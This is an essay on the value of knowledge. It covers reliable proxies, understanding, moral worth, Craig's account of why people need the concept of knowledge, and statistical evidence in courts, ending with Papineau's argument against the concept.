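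Agreement in every possible case is much harder to find. Mud and parasites are different things, so it is always possible to have one without the other, and the same is true of temperatures and columns of mercury. The clearest examples of complete agreement come from mathematics. To find out whether 738 is divisible by nine, a schoolchild can add its digits and get 18, which is divisible by nine, so 738 is too. The sum of the digits is a proxy for divisibility, but it can't give the wrong answer, because every whole number is a multiple of nine plus the sum of its digits (738 is 7 × 99 + 3 × 9 + 18). The child may add wrongly, but using the proxy carries no risk of its own.

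Here, though, the agreement between the test and the fact has a good explanation. David Faraci tried to describe perfect agreement without one. Eula thinks that her computer is running a program that finds prime numbers. It is actually a random number generator, but in every possible situation it produces the same numbers, all of them prime. Faraci thinks that Eula should give up her beliefs if she learns how the computer works, although they are as safe as beliefs can be. Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras reply that the example isn't coherent. If the generator is really random, it could have produced a number that isn't prime, and if it couldn't have, it isn't random. Bogardus and Perrin accept the reply, although they would welcome an example like this. Perhaps perfect agreement always has some explanation, which would make it very hard to judge a person whose beliefs agree perfectly with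 the facts but have no connection to them.

### When the match cannot fail

Temp may be the best example, if we suppose that his helper could not fail in any possible situation. Temp then has all the true beliefs about the temperature that he would have with a working thermometer, and no greater risk of error. If he is still worse off, the only explanation is that the right connection between belief and fact is valuable in itself.

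A reliabilist who is also a veritist can answer that nothing valuable is missing. Vandenburgh (2023) reports in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that some reliabilists already think relying on the wrong features is a problem only if it makes the results less reliable in practice. Vandenburgh disagrees because he thinks knowledge requires being right for the right reason. But he spells out this requirement largely in terms of safety, and Temp's beliefs are safe.

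An example of Pritchard's makes the reliabilist's answer quite attractive. A man wrongly believes that he is clairvoyant. His wife wants him to go on believing it, so she makes his predictions come true when she can, and she can fix any horse race. If you know all this, you can bet on the horse he picks for tomorrow as safely as if he could really foresee the result.

The opposing answer is that the husband is missing something. Presumably he wouldn't be content to hear that all his bets had won although he had never foreseen anything. Bogardus and Perrin support this answer with a version of the clock case in which the isotope has already frozen the clock at 8:22 and Smith happens to look at 8:22. A second isotope could have restarted the clock, so she would have been wrong in exactly the same proportion of nearby situations as in the original case. Her belief is true in both versions and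 no riskier in this one, but here she would have a reason to give it up if she found out what had happened. So whether she knows seems to depend on how her belief is actually connected to the facts, not only on her risk of error. A veritist can accept this point about knowledge and still say that Smith has lost nothing by not knowing, since she has the right time.

The husband's disappointment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he falsely believes that he is clairvoyant, much as Temp falsely believes that his thermometer works. A veritist can say that these mistakes are what is bad about their situations. If someone told Temp about the helper, he could go on using the broken thermometer and would surely know the temperature. Similarly, people who set a thermostat to 20 degrees often know that the room will be at 20, even though its temperature adjusts to their setting. So it is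 not always bad for facts to follow beliefs, at least when the believer knows that they do.

A fairer test would use people with no beliefs about thermometers, such as two small children who have learned to read the number on the wall and say how warm the room is. One lives in a house with a good thermometer, and the other lives in Temp's. They are right equally often and run the same risks, and neither has ever wondered how the number gets there, so neither is mistaken about the mechanism. The reliabilist thinks they are equally well off. On the opposing view, only the child with the good thermometer is finding out how warm her room is, and that is worth something even if she never notices the difference. Many people would probably agree that only she is finding something out, but it is much less clear that this makes her better off.

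## Understanding why, and acting for the right reasons

Neither of the children who read the temperature off the wall can say why her room is warm. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance matters more than whether a thermometer is properly connected. They argue that understanding is the state most worth having, and that epistemologists have spent too long on knowledge.

Kvanvig came to this view because he thought nobody could show that knowledge is worth more than what falls just short of it. He distinguishes *propositional* understanding, or understanding that something is the case, from *objectual* understanding, or understanding a subject such as combustion or quantum theory. People also understand *why* something is so, which means they grasp its explanation well enough to apply it to new or altered cases. This is close to what Socrates called *aitias logismos*.

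Kvanvig cares most about objectual understanding. A person understands a subject in this sense only if her beliefs about it are mostly true, including all the central ones, and she grasps how they fit together, for example which facts explain others or make them likely. In *The Value of Understanding* (2009) he argues that this isn't just understanding why each thing in the subject happens. If an electron is exactly as likely to go left as right, nothing explains why it went left, but a physicist can still understand the system.

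### Why understanding might be worth more

Kvanvig gives two main reasons for ranking understanding above knowledge. First, grasping how facts fit together has value beyond that of true beliefs about them, so the value of true belief doesn't swamp it. Second, understanding, unlike knowledge, needs no contrived condition to exclude luck, so every part of it adds value.

Pritchard's reason is that understanding is always an achievement, while knowledge often isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can know it is raining just by opening her eyes, whereas understanding usually takes more work. According to the survey article *Value of Understanding*, Pritchard thinks that "we would surely rather understand than merely know".

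Brogaard, in *I know. Therefore, I understand*, replies that Kvanvig does not compare like with like, because he sets understanding a whole subject against knowing a single fact. People also talk of knowing a subject, such as jazz or quantum theory, and this seems to require grasping connections just as much as understanding it does. And understanding that a meeting is at eleven seems to require no more grasp of connections than knowing that it is.

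Kvanvig answers that he could change his terms and keep his distinction between being right about something non-accidentally and grasping how a body of information fits together. He thinks the second has a special value. This is a fair defence of the distinction, but it makes his conclusion less striking. If Brogaard is right about the words, Kvanvig has shown only that knowing a subject is worth more than knowing one fact about it, which few people would have denied.

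Riggs draws a different lesson in a reply to Kvanvig in the same volume. A belief can gain value by being part of someone's understanding, much as a fuel injector is valuable because it helps a car to run. So a belief that isn't quite knowledge but is part of a historian's understanding may be worth more than isolated knowledge about something trivial. Riggs concludes that it would be enough for knowledge to have a kind of value that nothing else has, and that we shouldn't ask for a theory on which it always has more value.

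### What a correct answer leaves out

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines getting into his car and finding that all the gauges are dead. His mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. Grimm now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he has no idea how a switch could do that. More information may not help, since a student can accept every step of a proof on her teacher's word and still not see why the theorem is true. Elgin (2009), in *Is Understanding Factive?*, describes someone who has learned all the axioms, theorems and proofs of geometry by rote. Someone who understands geometry can also use it on new problems.

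Grimm borrows an account of this ability from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, grasping an explanation means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One could object that Grimm does understand a little about his car, since he can tell that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. He is sympathetic to this objection, which suggests that understanding comes in degrees.

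The ability matters most when conditions change. Suppose two mechanics follow the rule that a tyre has a leak if it has lost more than 0.3 bar of pressure in a month. Both are nearly always right all summer. Then the temperature falls from 20°C to −10°C, and tyres that were at 2.2 bar drop to about 1.9. One mechanic learned the rule by heart, and she starts looking for leaks in every car she checks.

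The other understands that air holds a tyre up because its molecules strike the rubber, and that they strike it less hard in the cold. In a fixed volume, the pressure of a given amount of air is proportional to its temperature above absolute zero, which is −273°C. The gauge shows only the pressure above atmospheric pressure, which is about 1 bar, so the full pressure in the summer was 3.2 bar. In the cold it should be 3.2 × 263/293 ≈ 2.87 bar, and the gauge should read 1.87. So she can tell that these tyres are sound and that one reading 1.6 probably isn't. She can also work out something the rule doesn't cover, which is that a tyre filled in a garage at 20°C needs about 2.57 bar on the gauge to read 2.2 outside.

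In July, though, both mechanics found the same leaks. Grimm suggests that people value understanding because it gives them control over their surroundings. This explains why the second mechanic is better off in January, but not why she would have been better off in July, unless we count an advantage she had no occasion to use.

But people also want explanations they will never use. Someone who asks why the dinosaurs died out would be disappointed by a correct answer that made no sense to her. The swamping argument doesn't seem to apply here, because she doesn't want the explanation as a way of making sure that they died out. A veritist could say that she just wants more true beliefs. But Elgin's two students of geometry could have the same true beliefs about the axioms and theorems, and the one who can reason with them still seems better off. This makes understanding a better candidate than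 reliability for something worth having for its own sake.

If understanding is what matters, a doctor who relies on a proxy such as muddy boots may be better placed than a colleague who looks through a microscope. The country doctor may know about the marsh and understand exactly why mud is a sign of malaria, while her colleague may match shapes on the slide to a chart without any idea what the shapes are.

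### Whether understanding survives luck

Kvanvig's second reason assumes that a person can understand something by luck. In his main example, a reader picks up an accurate book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America, when most other books on the subject are full of errors. Kvanvig thinks she doesn't know what the book taught her, because she could easily have picked up a different one. But he thinks she does understand why the Comanches were dominant, because she has the true explanation and sees how it works.

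Grimm replies that the answer depends on where the book's contents came from. The reader has neither knowledge nor understanding if the author invented everything and happened to be right, but may have both if the author was a careful expert. He supports this with an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick one of six books at random, and only one of the books gives the right capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asked people which child knew the capital, they tended to choose the one whose book gave Vienna, although that child had picked the book by luck. Grimm concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge in which the person grasps what she believes rather than merely assenting to it.

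DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, support the point with the example of a football reporter who makes up his match reports. He writes that the United States beat Italy because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud, and by chance this is what happened. A reader trusts the report and sees how a slip could lead to a goal. DePaul and Grimm think the reader neither knows that the United States scored nor understands why. Kvanvig is inclined to say that the reader does understand why they scored, but not how he came to understand it.

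The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Pritchard between them. He thinks understanding is incompatible with luck like the football reader's but compatible with luck in one's surroundings, such as being near a lot of bad books. Paulina Sliwa sides with Grimm.

The football example is hard because the reader passes Woodward's test. He can say that on a dry pitch the goalkeeper would probably have stayed on his feet. So he has understanding if it is just the ability to answer such questions correctly, but not if it also requires knowing what the cause was. If it does require that, then understanding, like knowledge, needs a condition against luck, and Kvanvig's second reason fails. DePaul and Grimm add that this may be a reason to distrust his original argument against knowledge. Kvanvig's first reason is unaffected either way, since grasping an explanation could be valuable even if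 a person also has to come by it in the right way.

### Laws that aren't strictly true

The mechanic's calculation uses the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Elgin points out that no such gas could exist. Yet physicists use the law to understand real gases, and they don't regard it as a temporary substitute for something more accurate. She calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and concludes that the central claims in someone's understanding of a subject don't have to be true.

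Elgin compares an idealisation to a paint company's sample card. The card differs from a painted wall in size and material, but it has the same colour and draws attention to that colour. Similarly, an ideal gas shares some features with real gases and makes those features easier to see. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin adds that scientists should leave some details out of a model, because too much information hides the pattern.

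Kvanvig replies that understanding a model is different from understanding the world. To understand real gases through the ideal gas law, a scientist has to realise how far the law departs from them, and what she then believes about real gases is true. This seems right about the mechanic if she thinks only that the air in a tyre behaves very nearly as the law says, which is true at these pressures.

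It works less well for Elgin's historical examples. Copernicus thought that the Earth goes round the sun in a circle. This was false, since the orbit is an ellipse, and he didn't offer it as a useful simplification. But he surely understood the motion of the planets better than astronomers who put the Earth at the centre. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes is closer to understanding evolution than one who thinks they descended from butterflies, although biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't strictly an ape. Kvanvig thinks that calling such views "understanding" is a courtesy, like calling current theories "scientific knowledge" while admitting that some of them are probably wrong.

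Riggs describes a man who understands his wife well but believes that her fear of water began with a boating accident when she was three. In fact she fell off a pier when she was two, and her parents made up the accident to hide their neglect. Kvanvig says that the husband understands her character but not her history. That is a good answer, and it suggests a similar compromise about Copernicus. He understood why the planets sometimes appear to move backwards, because that depends on the Earth's motion and not on the exact shape of its orbit. Someone can therefore understand a good deal through a false theory, as long as the explanation doesn't depend on the false parts.

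### Kant's shopkeeper

People can also do the right thing for a reason that has nothing to do with what makes it right. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Benzenberg (2019) explains in *Moral worth and knowledge* that the shopkeeper does the right thing, but his actions have no moral worth.

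*From duty for the right reasons* defines moral worth roughly this way: an act has moral worth if it is right and the person's motives make it no accident that she did what was right, so that she deserves praise for it. The shopkeeper's honesty is accidental in this sense because his motive is profit, and the price would have been just as fair if he had made no profit from it. His honesty isn't accidental in the ordinary sense, since he has a sound commercial reason for it and sticks to it.

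According to Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose overcharging a child is wrong because she trusts the shopkeeper and can't check the price. Then his honesty has moral worth if he charges her fairly for that reason, even if he isn't thinking about morality. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is wrong to help. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim as a human being, even if he couldn't put it that way himself.

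Sliwa disagrees, arguing in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that an act has moral worth only if the person is moved both by a concern to do what is right and by her knowledge that the act is right. This implies that Huck's act has no moral worth unless he somehow knew it was right, which many people will find hard to accept.

But good feelings can also lead someone to do the right thing by luck. Barbara Herman imagined a kind person who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and goes to help. If the stranger works there, this is a good deed, but the helper would have been just as quick to help a thief. Sliwa's condition explains what is missing, which is the knowledge that helping is right. A follower of Arpaly could plausibly reply that the helper still deserves some praise for wanting to help someone in difficulty, and that he should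 also have been more careful.

### Taking someone's word for what is right

Alison Hills thinks that moral knowledge isn't enough. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking them through herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, if her friend is right. But she lacks what Hills calls moral understanding, the ability to explain why an act is right or wrong, follow other people's explanations, and reach moral conclusions for oneself. If someone offered her fish, or a leather coat, she would have to ask her friend again. Like the statesmen in the *Meno*, she couldn't teach anyone else either. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes its title from Hills's remark that a virtuous person is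 "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one.

According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argue that nobody can perform a morally worthy action by deferring to someone else. If Eleanor turns down a steak only because her friend said eating it is wrong, she isn't responding to whatever makes it wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, also discusses whether relying on other people's moral judgements damages one's character.

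The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding matters, but denies that this makes moral testimony bad. Relying on a friend's judgement may be less than ideal, but Eleanor wouldn't understand any more if she ignored her friend and ate the steak. This is surely right. She can also stop eating meat today and think about the reasons tomorrow, which would be better than doing wrong while she works them out.

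Sliwa has a simpler account of what Eleanor needs. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. For example, someone who was bullied at school may see at once that a joke is cruel without being able to explain why. On Sliwa's view, Eleanor's refusal can also have moral worth, since she cares about doing right and knows that she is doing it. That seems fair to someone who gives up a pleasure because she has learned that it is wrong, although she would deserve more credit if she could have worked it out herself.

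Sinhababu (2024) argues in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* that moral worth does not even require knowledge. In one example, two people text a wise rabbi to ask a moral question. The rabbi answers one, and a thief who stole the rabbi's phone answers the other, by chance giving the same advice. Only the first person comes to know what is right, but Sinhababu thinks that if both act on the advice, their actions have equal moral worth. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, finds this unconvincing.

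A third person might get bad advice from the thief and follow it. She would be as conscientious as the other two, so if conscientiousness is all that earns praise, she would deserve as much praise as they do. But her act would be wrong, so it couldn't have moral worth. The person who got good advice from the thief avoided acting wrongly only by luck. Sinhababu's example shows that luck needn't affect how much we admire someone for trying to do right, but it less clearly shows that the person who got good advice from the thief deserves equal credit for succeeding.

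### When honesty always pays

The shopkeeper gets no credit on any of these views, and more knowledge wouldn't change that. He may know that fair prices are right, and even understand why, but that isn't his reason for charging them.

This makes him different from the country doctor, who wants to find out who has malaria and uses mud as a sign of it. If she learned that the mud was misleading, she would look for a better sign. The shopkeeper doesn't use profit as a sign of what is fair, so if honesty stopped paying, he could start cheating without being mistaken about what fairness requires.

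But suppose honesty never stops being profitable for the shopkeeper. He lives in a small town where customers compare prices, and he dies without ever having overcharged anyone. His rival charged the same prices all her life because she thought it wrong to take advantage of people. It is natural to say he was worse than she was, but this could mean several things.

His sales were as fair as hers, since his customers got the same goods for the same money. At most, each sale did him less credit. The claim could also mean that he was a worse *person*, because he didn't care about his customers and would have cheated a child if it had paid. This was true of him all along, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Or it could mean that he was a worse *risk*. If a new road had brought in travellers who would never come back, his customers would have had reason to worry about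 him but not about her.

The better person isn't always more reliable. Suppose the rival cares about her customers but is weak, and when the rent is due she overcharges one customer in twenty. The shopkeeper has an inspector watching him and never overcharges anyone. A customer who only wants a fair price should go to him. Yet on Arpaly's view, the rival's nineteen honest sales have moral worth and none of his do. So we can't measure the moral worth of what people have done by how well we can expect them to behave.

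A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may reply that only the expectation matters. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves another person from drowning does right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Mill thought that motives matter to our opinion of the person, especially when they show what he is likely to do in future. On this view, we think badly of the shopkeeper because people with his motives usually cheat when they can get away with it. If this shopkeeper never can, we have nothing to object to. We may still disapprove, but only because disapproval is a useful habit that we can't easily suspend in unusual cases.

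This explains much of how people treat motives. Hardly anyone asks why a baker is honest when the prices are on the wall, but parents care very much why a babysitter is kind, because they won't be there to see how the babysitter behaves. It also explains why we would want to know the shopkeeper's motives before the new road opened.

The consequentialist view is less convincing about people who are close to each other. Suppose a man visits his aunt every Sunday for twenty years only because he hopes to inherit her house. He is good company, and she dies without suspecting anything. His motive can no longer lead him to treat her badly, but most people would still think that he was a worse nephew than one who was fond of her, and that she had missed something she wanted. A consequentialist could agree by counting real affection as a good that actions should promote, but then motives matter for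 their own sake, not just because of what they lead people to do. Customers don't usually want affection from a shopkeeper, so the consequentialist may be right that his customers lost nothing, even if he was a worse man than his rival.

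## What the concept of knowledge is for, and whether we need it

The philosopher Edward Craig thought that we have a concept of knowledge because we need to decide whom to believe, much as the shopkeeper's customers had to decide whom to buy from. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he asked what people need the concept for and whether a concept that met this need would resemble ours, rather than looking for a definition. The need must be very widespread. Hannon reports in *Knowledge, Concept of* that "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English, and that every human language allegedly has a word with the same meaning.

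### Choosing whom to ask

Craig starts from an imaginary "state of nature". As Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, explain, it is a small community of people who talk face to face, co-operate, and depend on one another for information. They aren't all equally good at finding things out. Someone who can't see whether a tiger is coming has to ask, and she needs an informant who is

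- as likely to be right as her purposes require;
- honest;
- able to convince her;
- within reach;
- able to make himself understood; and
- recognisable as a good person to ask.

These aren't strict conditions, since the concept can still be useful when one of them fails. But the last explains a good deal about the concept. The inquirer can't check an informant's answer against the truth, or she wouldn't need to ask. She has to rely on something observable that correlates with being right, which Craig calls an indicator property. If she wants to know whether a tiger is nearby, an informant's being at the top of a tree might be one, since he can see farther from there.

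This suggests why Meno's question seemed so hard. Queloz (2018), in *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology*, describes Bernard Williams's distinction between an examiner, who has the answer and asks whether someone else knows it, and an inquirer, who lacks the answer and asks who knows it. Socrates put Meno in the examiner's position by telling him that the second guide's opinion was right, which makes it hard to see why anything else about the guide should matter. Suppose instead that two villagers disagree about whether a bear went into a cave. One has been sitting on a rock opposite the cave, and the other has been asleep. An inquirer can believe the one on the rock because he was in a position to see, even though she can't yet tell which of them is right.

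But she would be satisfied with an informant who is good enough for her, and our concept of knowledge seems to demand more. Craig's explanation is that people also recommend informants to one another. An informant who has only glanced at the sky may be good enough for someone deciding whether to take a coat, but not for someone about to take a boat out. A recommendation that anyone can use has to satisfy even very demanding inquirers, and they won't accept an informant who is right by luck. People also begin to ask whether they themselves know, and to treat a recommendation as itself a sign of a good informant. The resulting concept applies even to people nobody plans to ask.

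Craig didn't mean that this happened in prehistory. Queloz compares the method to reverse engineering, and reads the later stages of the story as less simplified descriptions of needs that people have all along. So we should judge the story by whether it fits the way people use the concept of knowledge. It fits Mr Truetemp quite well. At first nobody, including Truetemp, can tell that he is the man to ask about the temperature. Once he has checked his beliefs against a thermometer, he can recommend himself, which may be why he then seems to know.

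Williamson objected that Craig starts from a need for true beliefs, as though this were more basic than the need for knowledge. Queloz thinks Craig can avoid the dispute. People need the truth about whether the bear is in the cave, and Craig's story works equally well whether we say they need to believe that truth or to know it.

### The inquirer's own proxies

Craig's inquirer uses a person's position at the top of a tree as a proxy for being right about tigers. The proxy is imperfect, since a man may have climbed up to pick fruit, and a woman on the ground may have heard the tiger growl. The inquirer relies on a proxy just as the country doctor looking at boots does, so Craig's account can hardly imply that doing so is a mistake.

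It does suggest why people hesitate to say that the doctor knows who has malaria. She is a good person to ask in her own district while the road stays unpaved, but her colleague with the microscope is a good person to ask almost anywhere. If we use "knows" to recommend someone to people whose circumstances we can't foresee, the word suits the colleague better. But then the colleague's advantage depends on how many people could safely rely on each of them, and a patient in the village this week could rely on either.

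### Other uses for the word

Other philosophers think people talk about knowledge mainly for a different reason. Some say that calling something knowledge marks the point at which inquiry can stop. J. L. Austin thought that saying "I know" gives other people an assurance, much as a promise does. Others have suggested that we use the concept to identify facts we can treat as reasons for acting, to decide who deserves blame, or to honour people.

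The suggestion about ending inquiry explains why people want knowledge for themselves, which Craig's starting point leaves out. Millar (2011), in *Why Knowledge Matters*, argues that an inquiry is a task, and that anyone with a task needs to be able to tell when it is finished. If your sister phones to say that she has arrived, you can stop wondering, but if you only work out that her train was unlikely to be late, the question is still open, even if you are confident. Similarly, a gamekeeper can establish from tracks that deer have passed, but not from the fact that they usually pass by this time of day. Millar accepts relying on signs, such as tracks, as long as they settle the matter.

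Mikkel Gerken points out that some ordinary remarks about knowledge serve none of these purposes. Two friends discussing the history of astronomy might say that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth goes round the Sun, though neither wants to be told whether it does. In another example, Samson tells Sally that there is coffee in the pot, and she answers "I know" to remind him that she hates coffee. Kusch and McKenna reply that a tool can have several purposes. A Swiss Army knife is both a knife and a saw, and people can use a screwdriver as a hammer without casting doubt on what screwdrivers are for. The reply is sensible, but it makes it harder to argue from the purpose of the concept to any particular theory of knowledge.

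A more serious worry is that none of this may show that knowledge is worth having. Queloz, in *Our most abstract concepts emerged as solutions to our needs*, observes that a dog can know where to find his food, and get along perfectly well, without having any idea of what knowledge is. So the value of having the concept is different from the value of knowing. Kusch and McKenna consider a similar objection, that we learn nothing important about water from the history of the word "water". They answer that such histories can be philosophically interesting, because the way people think about water affects how they live. That is true, but it doesn't show that knowledge itself is valuable. Similarly, stars in a restaurant guide help people choose where to eat without making the food taste better. Craig explains very well why an inquirer wants an informant who knows, but he does much less to explain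 why the informant, who already has the truth, is better off for knowing it.

### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

The suggestion about reasons for acting could fill this gap, because it gives the person who knows an advantage of her own. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued in 2008 that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. Suppose you have one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a single prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You might reason that your ticket is a loser, so a cent is better than nothing. You are almost certainly right about the ticket, but on Hawthorne and Stanley's view this is bad reasoning because you don't know that the ticket is a loser.

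Then, like Lottie, you read in a newspaper that another number has won. Now it seems fine to take the cent or throw the ticket away. But if the newspaper misprints the winning number once in every thousand draws, its report is ten times as likely to be wrong as the assumption that any given ticket has lost. People seem to pay attention to whether they know rather than to how likely they are to be wrong.

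But the reader of the newspaper still has the odds as well as the report. She is wrong only if her ticket won and the newspaper printed this other number by mistake. If a misprint is equally likely to show any wrong number, the chance of that is about one in ten million. The report therefore lowers the average value of her ticket from 50 cents to a twentieth of a cent. She should refuse a cent for it before she sees the newspaper and accept it afterwards, and we can explain both decisions by expected value, without appealing to knowledge.

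David Papineau, a philosopher who thinks we should give up the concept of knowledge, has a more troubling version. In an essay quoted in the blog post *Knowledge is awesome* (2019), he imagines people who read in a newspaper that they had four of the six winning numbers and throw their tickets away. He says that if the newspaper is unreliable enough to have misprinted the other two, the chance that they hold the winning ticket could well have gone up. This is possible, but only if the newspaper is very unreliable. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, and misprints are random, the chance goes up only if the newspaper gets exactly two numbers wrong more than about once in 1,030 draws.

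Hawthorne and Stanley's principle also forbids less than it seems to. You know that your ticket has a one in 10,000 chance of winning, and you can act on that. If the country doctor knows that 95 per cent of her feverish patients with muddy boots have malaria, she can prescribe a drug on that basis without claiming to know that this patient has malaria. The principle makes a practical difference only where a known probability, however high, isn't an acceptable basis for a decision. Many people think court verdicts are like this.

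### The blue bus and the prison yard

A bus knocks down a pedestrian and drives away. Nobody saw its colour, but 95 per cent of the buses in the city are blue, and one company owns all the blue ones. If the pedestrian sues, she only has to show that the bus was *more likely than not* blue. The puzzle, as Avraham describes it in *On Statistics and Law*, is that courts won't hold the company liable because of the percentage alone, but they will if an equally reliable eyewitness says the bus was blue. The example is modelled on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts ruled in 1945 that "mathematical chances" alone were not enough.

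For a fair comparison, the eyewitness has to be in a different city, where half the buses are blue. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, her word makes it 95 per cent likely that the bus was blue. In the original city, her word and the percentage of blue buses together would make it more than 99 per cent likely, just as the newspaper and the odds together were better evidence than the odds alone.

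*The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* (Ross 2022) presents a starker, criminal version. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them attack a guard. The other prisoner takes no part, and no evidence shows which one he is. Any prisoner the state puts on trial is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think a court should acquit him.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove, and that the statistical evidence in such cases lacks one. If the bus was blue, its colour caused the eyewitness to say so, but the company's share of the city's buses would have been the same whichever bus hit the pedestrian.

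This describes the difference well, and the slide and the boots differ in much the same way. But like the boots, it doesn't explain why the link should matter if the figures are just as good. A hundred convictions that were each 95 per cent certain to be correct would imprison about five innocent people, while convicting all hundred prisoners in the yard would punish only one innocent person.

### Incentives

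In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, And The Legal Value Of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) offer a practical answer. They apply the idea of sensitivity to verdicts. A verdict that follows from the percentage in the prison yard isn't sensitive, because the court would have convicted the innocent prisoner too. They think courts should care about this because insensitive verdicts weaken people's incentives to obey the law, not because sensitivity matters for its own sake.

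Suppose a prisoner is deciding whether to join the attack and expects the court to convict on the percentage of prisoners who took part. He will get the same sentence whether he joins or not, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay out. If he instead expects a witness who identifies 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of everyone else, joining raises his chance of conviction from 5 to 95 per cent. If the sentence is ten years, that would add nine years in prison on average.

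The argument applies less well to the bus case. If the blue company has to pay whenever nobody can identify the bus, it still saves money by driving more carefully, since it will have fewer accidents to pay for. Its small rival has no such incentive, because it never pays. And the prisoner will be deterred unless he can predict that no witness will turn up, which he usually can't. Avraham thinks it is wrong to make someone liable merely because he belongs to a group that the figures point to, even if direct evidence would be no more certain. He takes this, rather than deterrence, to be the real point.

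Enoch, Fisher and Spectre's later paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* attacks the idea that courts should want knowledge as such. They ask you to imagine designing the legal system your children will live under. How many more false convictions would you accept so that the courts could do better at *knowing* their findings? If the answer is none, you don't value knowledge for its own sake in court, and they accuse anyone who does of "knowledge fetishism". They accept that there can be good reasons to give up some accuracy. For example, courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even when it is good evidence, because this discourages illegal searches. Enoch, Fisher and Spectre can't find a similar reason to give up accuracy for knowledge.

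Ross replies that half of this challenge does not apply. If a court requires knowledge *in addition to* the existing standard of proof, it will convict fewer people, so it won't convict more innocent ones. But it will free more of the guilty, and some of them will commit further crimes. Ross agrees that this needs a justification.

### Papineau's case against knowledge

Papineau thinks no justification exists. In *The disvalue of knowledge* (2019), he calls the concept a relic of a bygone age and says people are wrong to suppose it is harmless. He argues that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics and does similar damage everywhere else.

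Papineau's argument about courts compares error rates. Judges will convict on an eyewitness's word if it leaves no reasonable doubt, which those who give a number seem to put at about 95 per cent certainty. They won't convict on statistics alone, even when these make guilt 99 per cent likely. Yet a true verdict is just as true if it comes from statistics, and statistics like these produce true verdicts more often. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but acquitting everyone in the prison yard lets ninety-nine guilty people escape to spare one innocent person. Papineau concludes that philosophers have failed to find the logic behind this practice because it has none.

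He finds the same habit outside the courts. Passages quoted in *Can't We Just Dispense with Knowledge?* (2019) describe people who trust a neighbour's recommendation of a washing machine over a magazine's careful survey, and who buy insurance after a friend's mishap even though the actuarial risk is minimal. In each case they prefer weak evidence that looks like direct knowledge to stronger statistical evidence.

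Papineau thinks the concept of knowledge belongs to an older way of thinking, and that it became redundant once people had the idea of belief. We can now divide people into those with true beliefs, those with false beliefs, and those with no opinion. That is enough to predict what they will do, and to see why we should want true beliefs ourselves. Asking whether they also *know* adds nothing useful and makes us less accurate.

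If Papineau is right, knowledge is worth no more than reliably true belief, and caring about it makes people worse at getting true beliefs. This seems largely correct about how people choose washing machines. A reader of the second post objects that the magazine's figures also come from somebody else, who may have been biased. That is a reason to check who compiled the figures, but not a reason to trust a neighbour who has owned one machine.

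The argument is weaker against Craig. His inquirer does not yet know which beliefs are true, so she can't use Papineau's three categories to decide whom to ask. Papineau would presumably tell her to consider who is *likely* to be right, which would often work better than looking for someone who knows. But probabilities are hard to estimate and to pass on, and "ask Anna, she knows" is quick. People may therefore need a rough concept like knowledge, even if it misleads them when good estimates are available.

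### What a verdict is for

Courts usually have time to consider the figures, so Papineau's critics need a different reply there. One reply is that the prison yard case is nothing like a real trial. *Knowledge is awesome* asks why this prisoner is on trial and not one of the others, and why nobody can ask the guards what they saw. In practice, a prosecutor who offers only a percentage probably hasn't looked very hard for other evidence. If courts accepted percentages, the police would have less reason to look for witnesses. Papineau could accept this, since it suggests that rejecting bare statistics makes courts *more* accurate in the long run. But the reply doesn't help with the case as described, where no more evidence can be found.

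Ross's own reply is that we blame people only if we believe that they did wrong. If you are 60 per cent confident that a colleague stole your lunch, you don't blame him 60 per cent as much as you would if you were certain. The state can reasonably quarantine someone who has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a deadly disease, because it is managing a risk and not accusing him of anything. A criminal court, however, accuses people on behalf of everyone else. Ross thinks its verdicts are legitimate only if a reasonable member of society who considered the same evidence could believe that the defendant was guilty, because otherwise the court would just be managing risks.

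Papineau answers that we should also change how we blame people. He thinks we could go on praising and blaming much as before, on slightly different grounds, and that our blame would then fall more often on people who deserve it. Ross doubts that the change would be so small.

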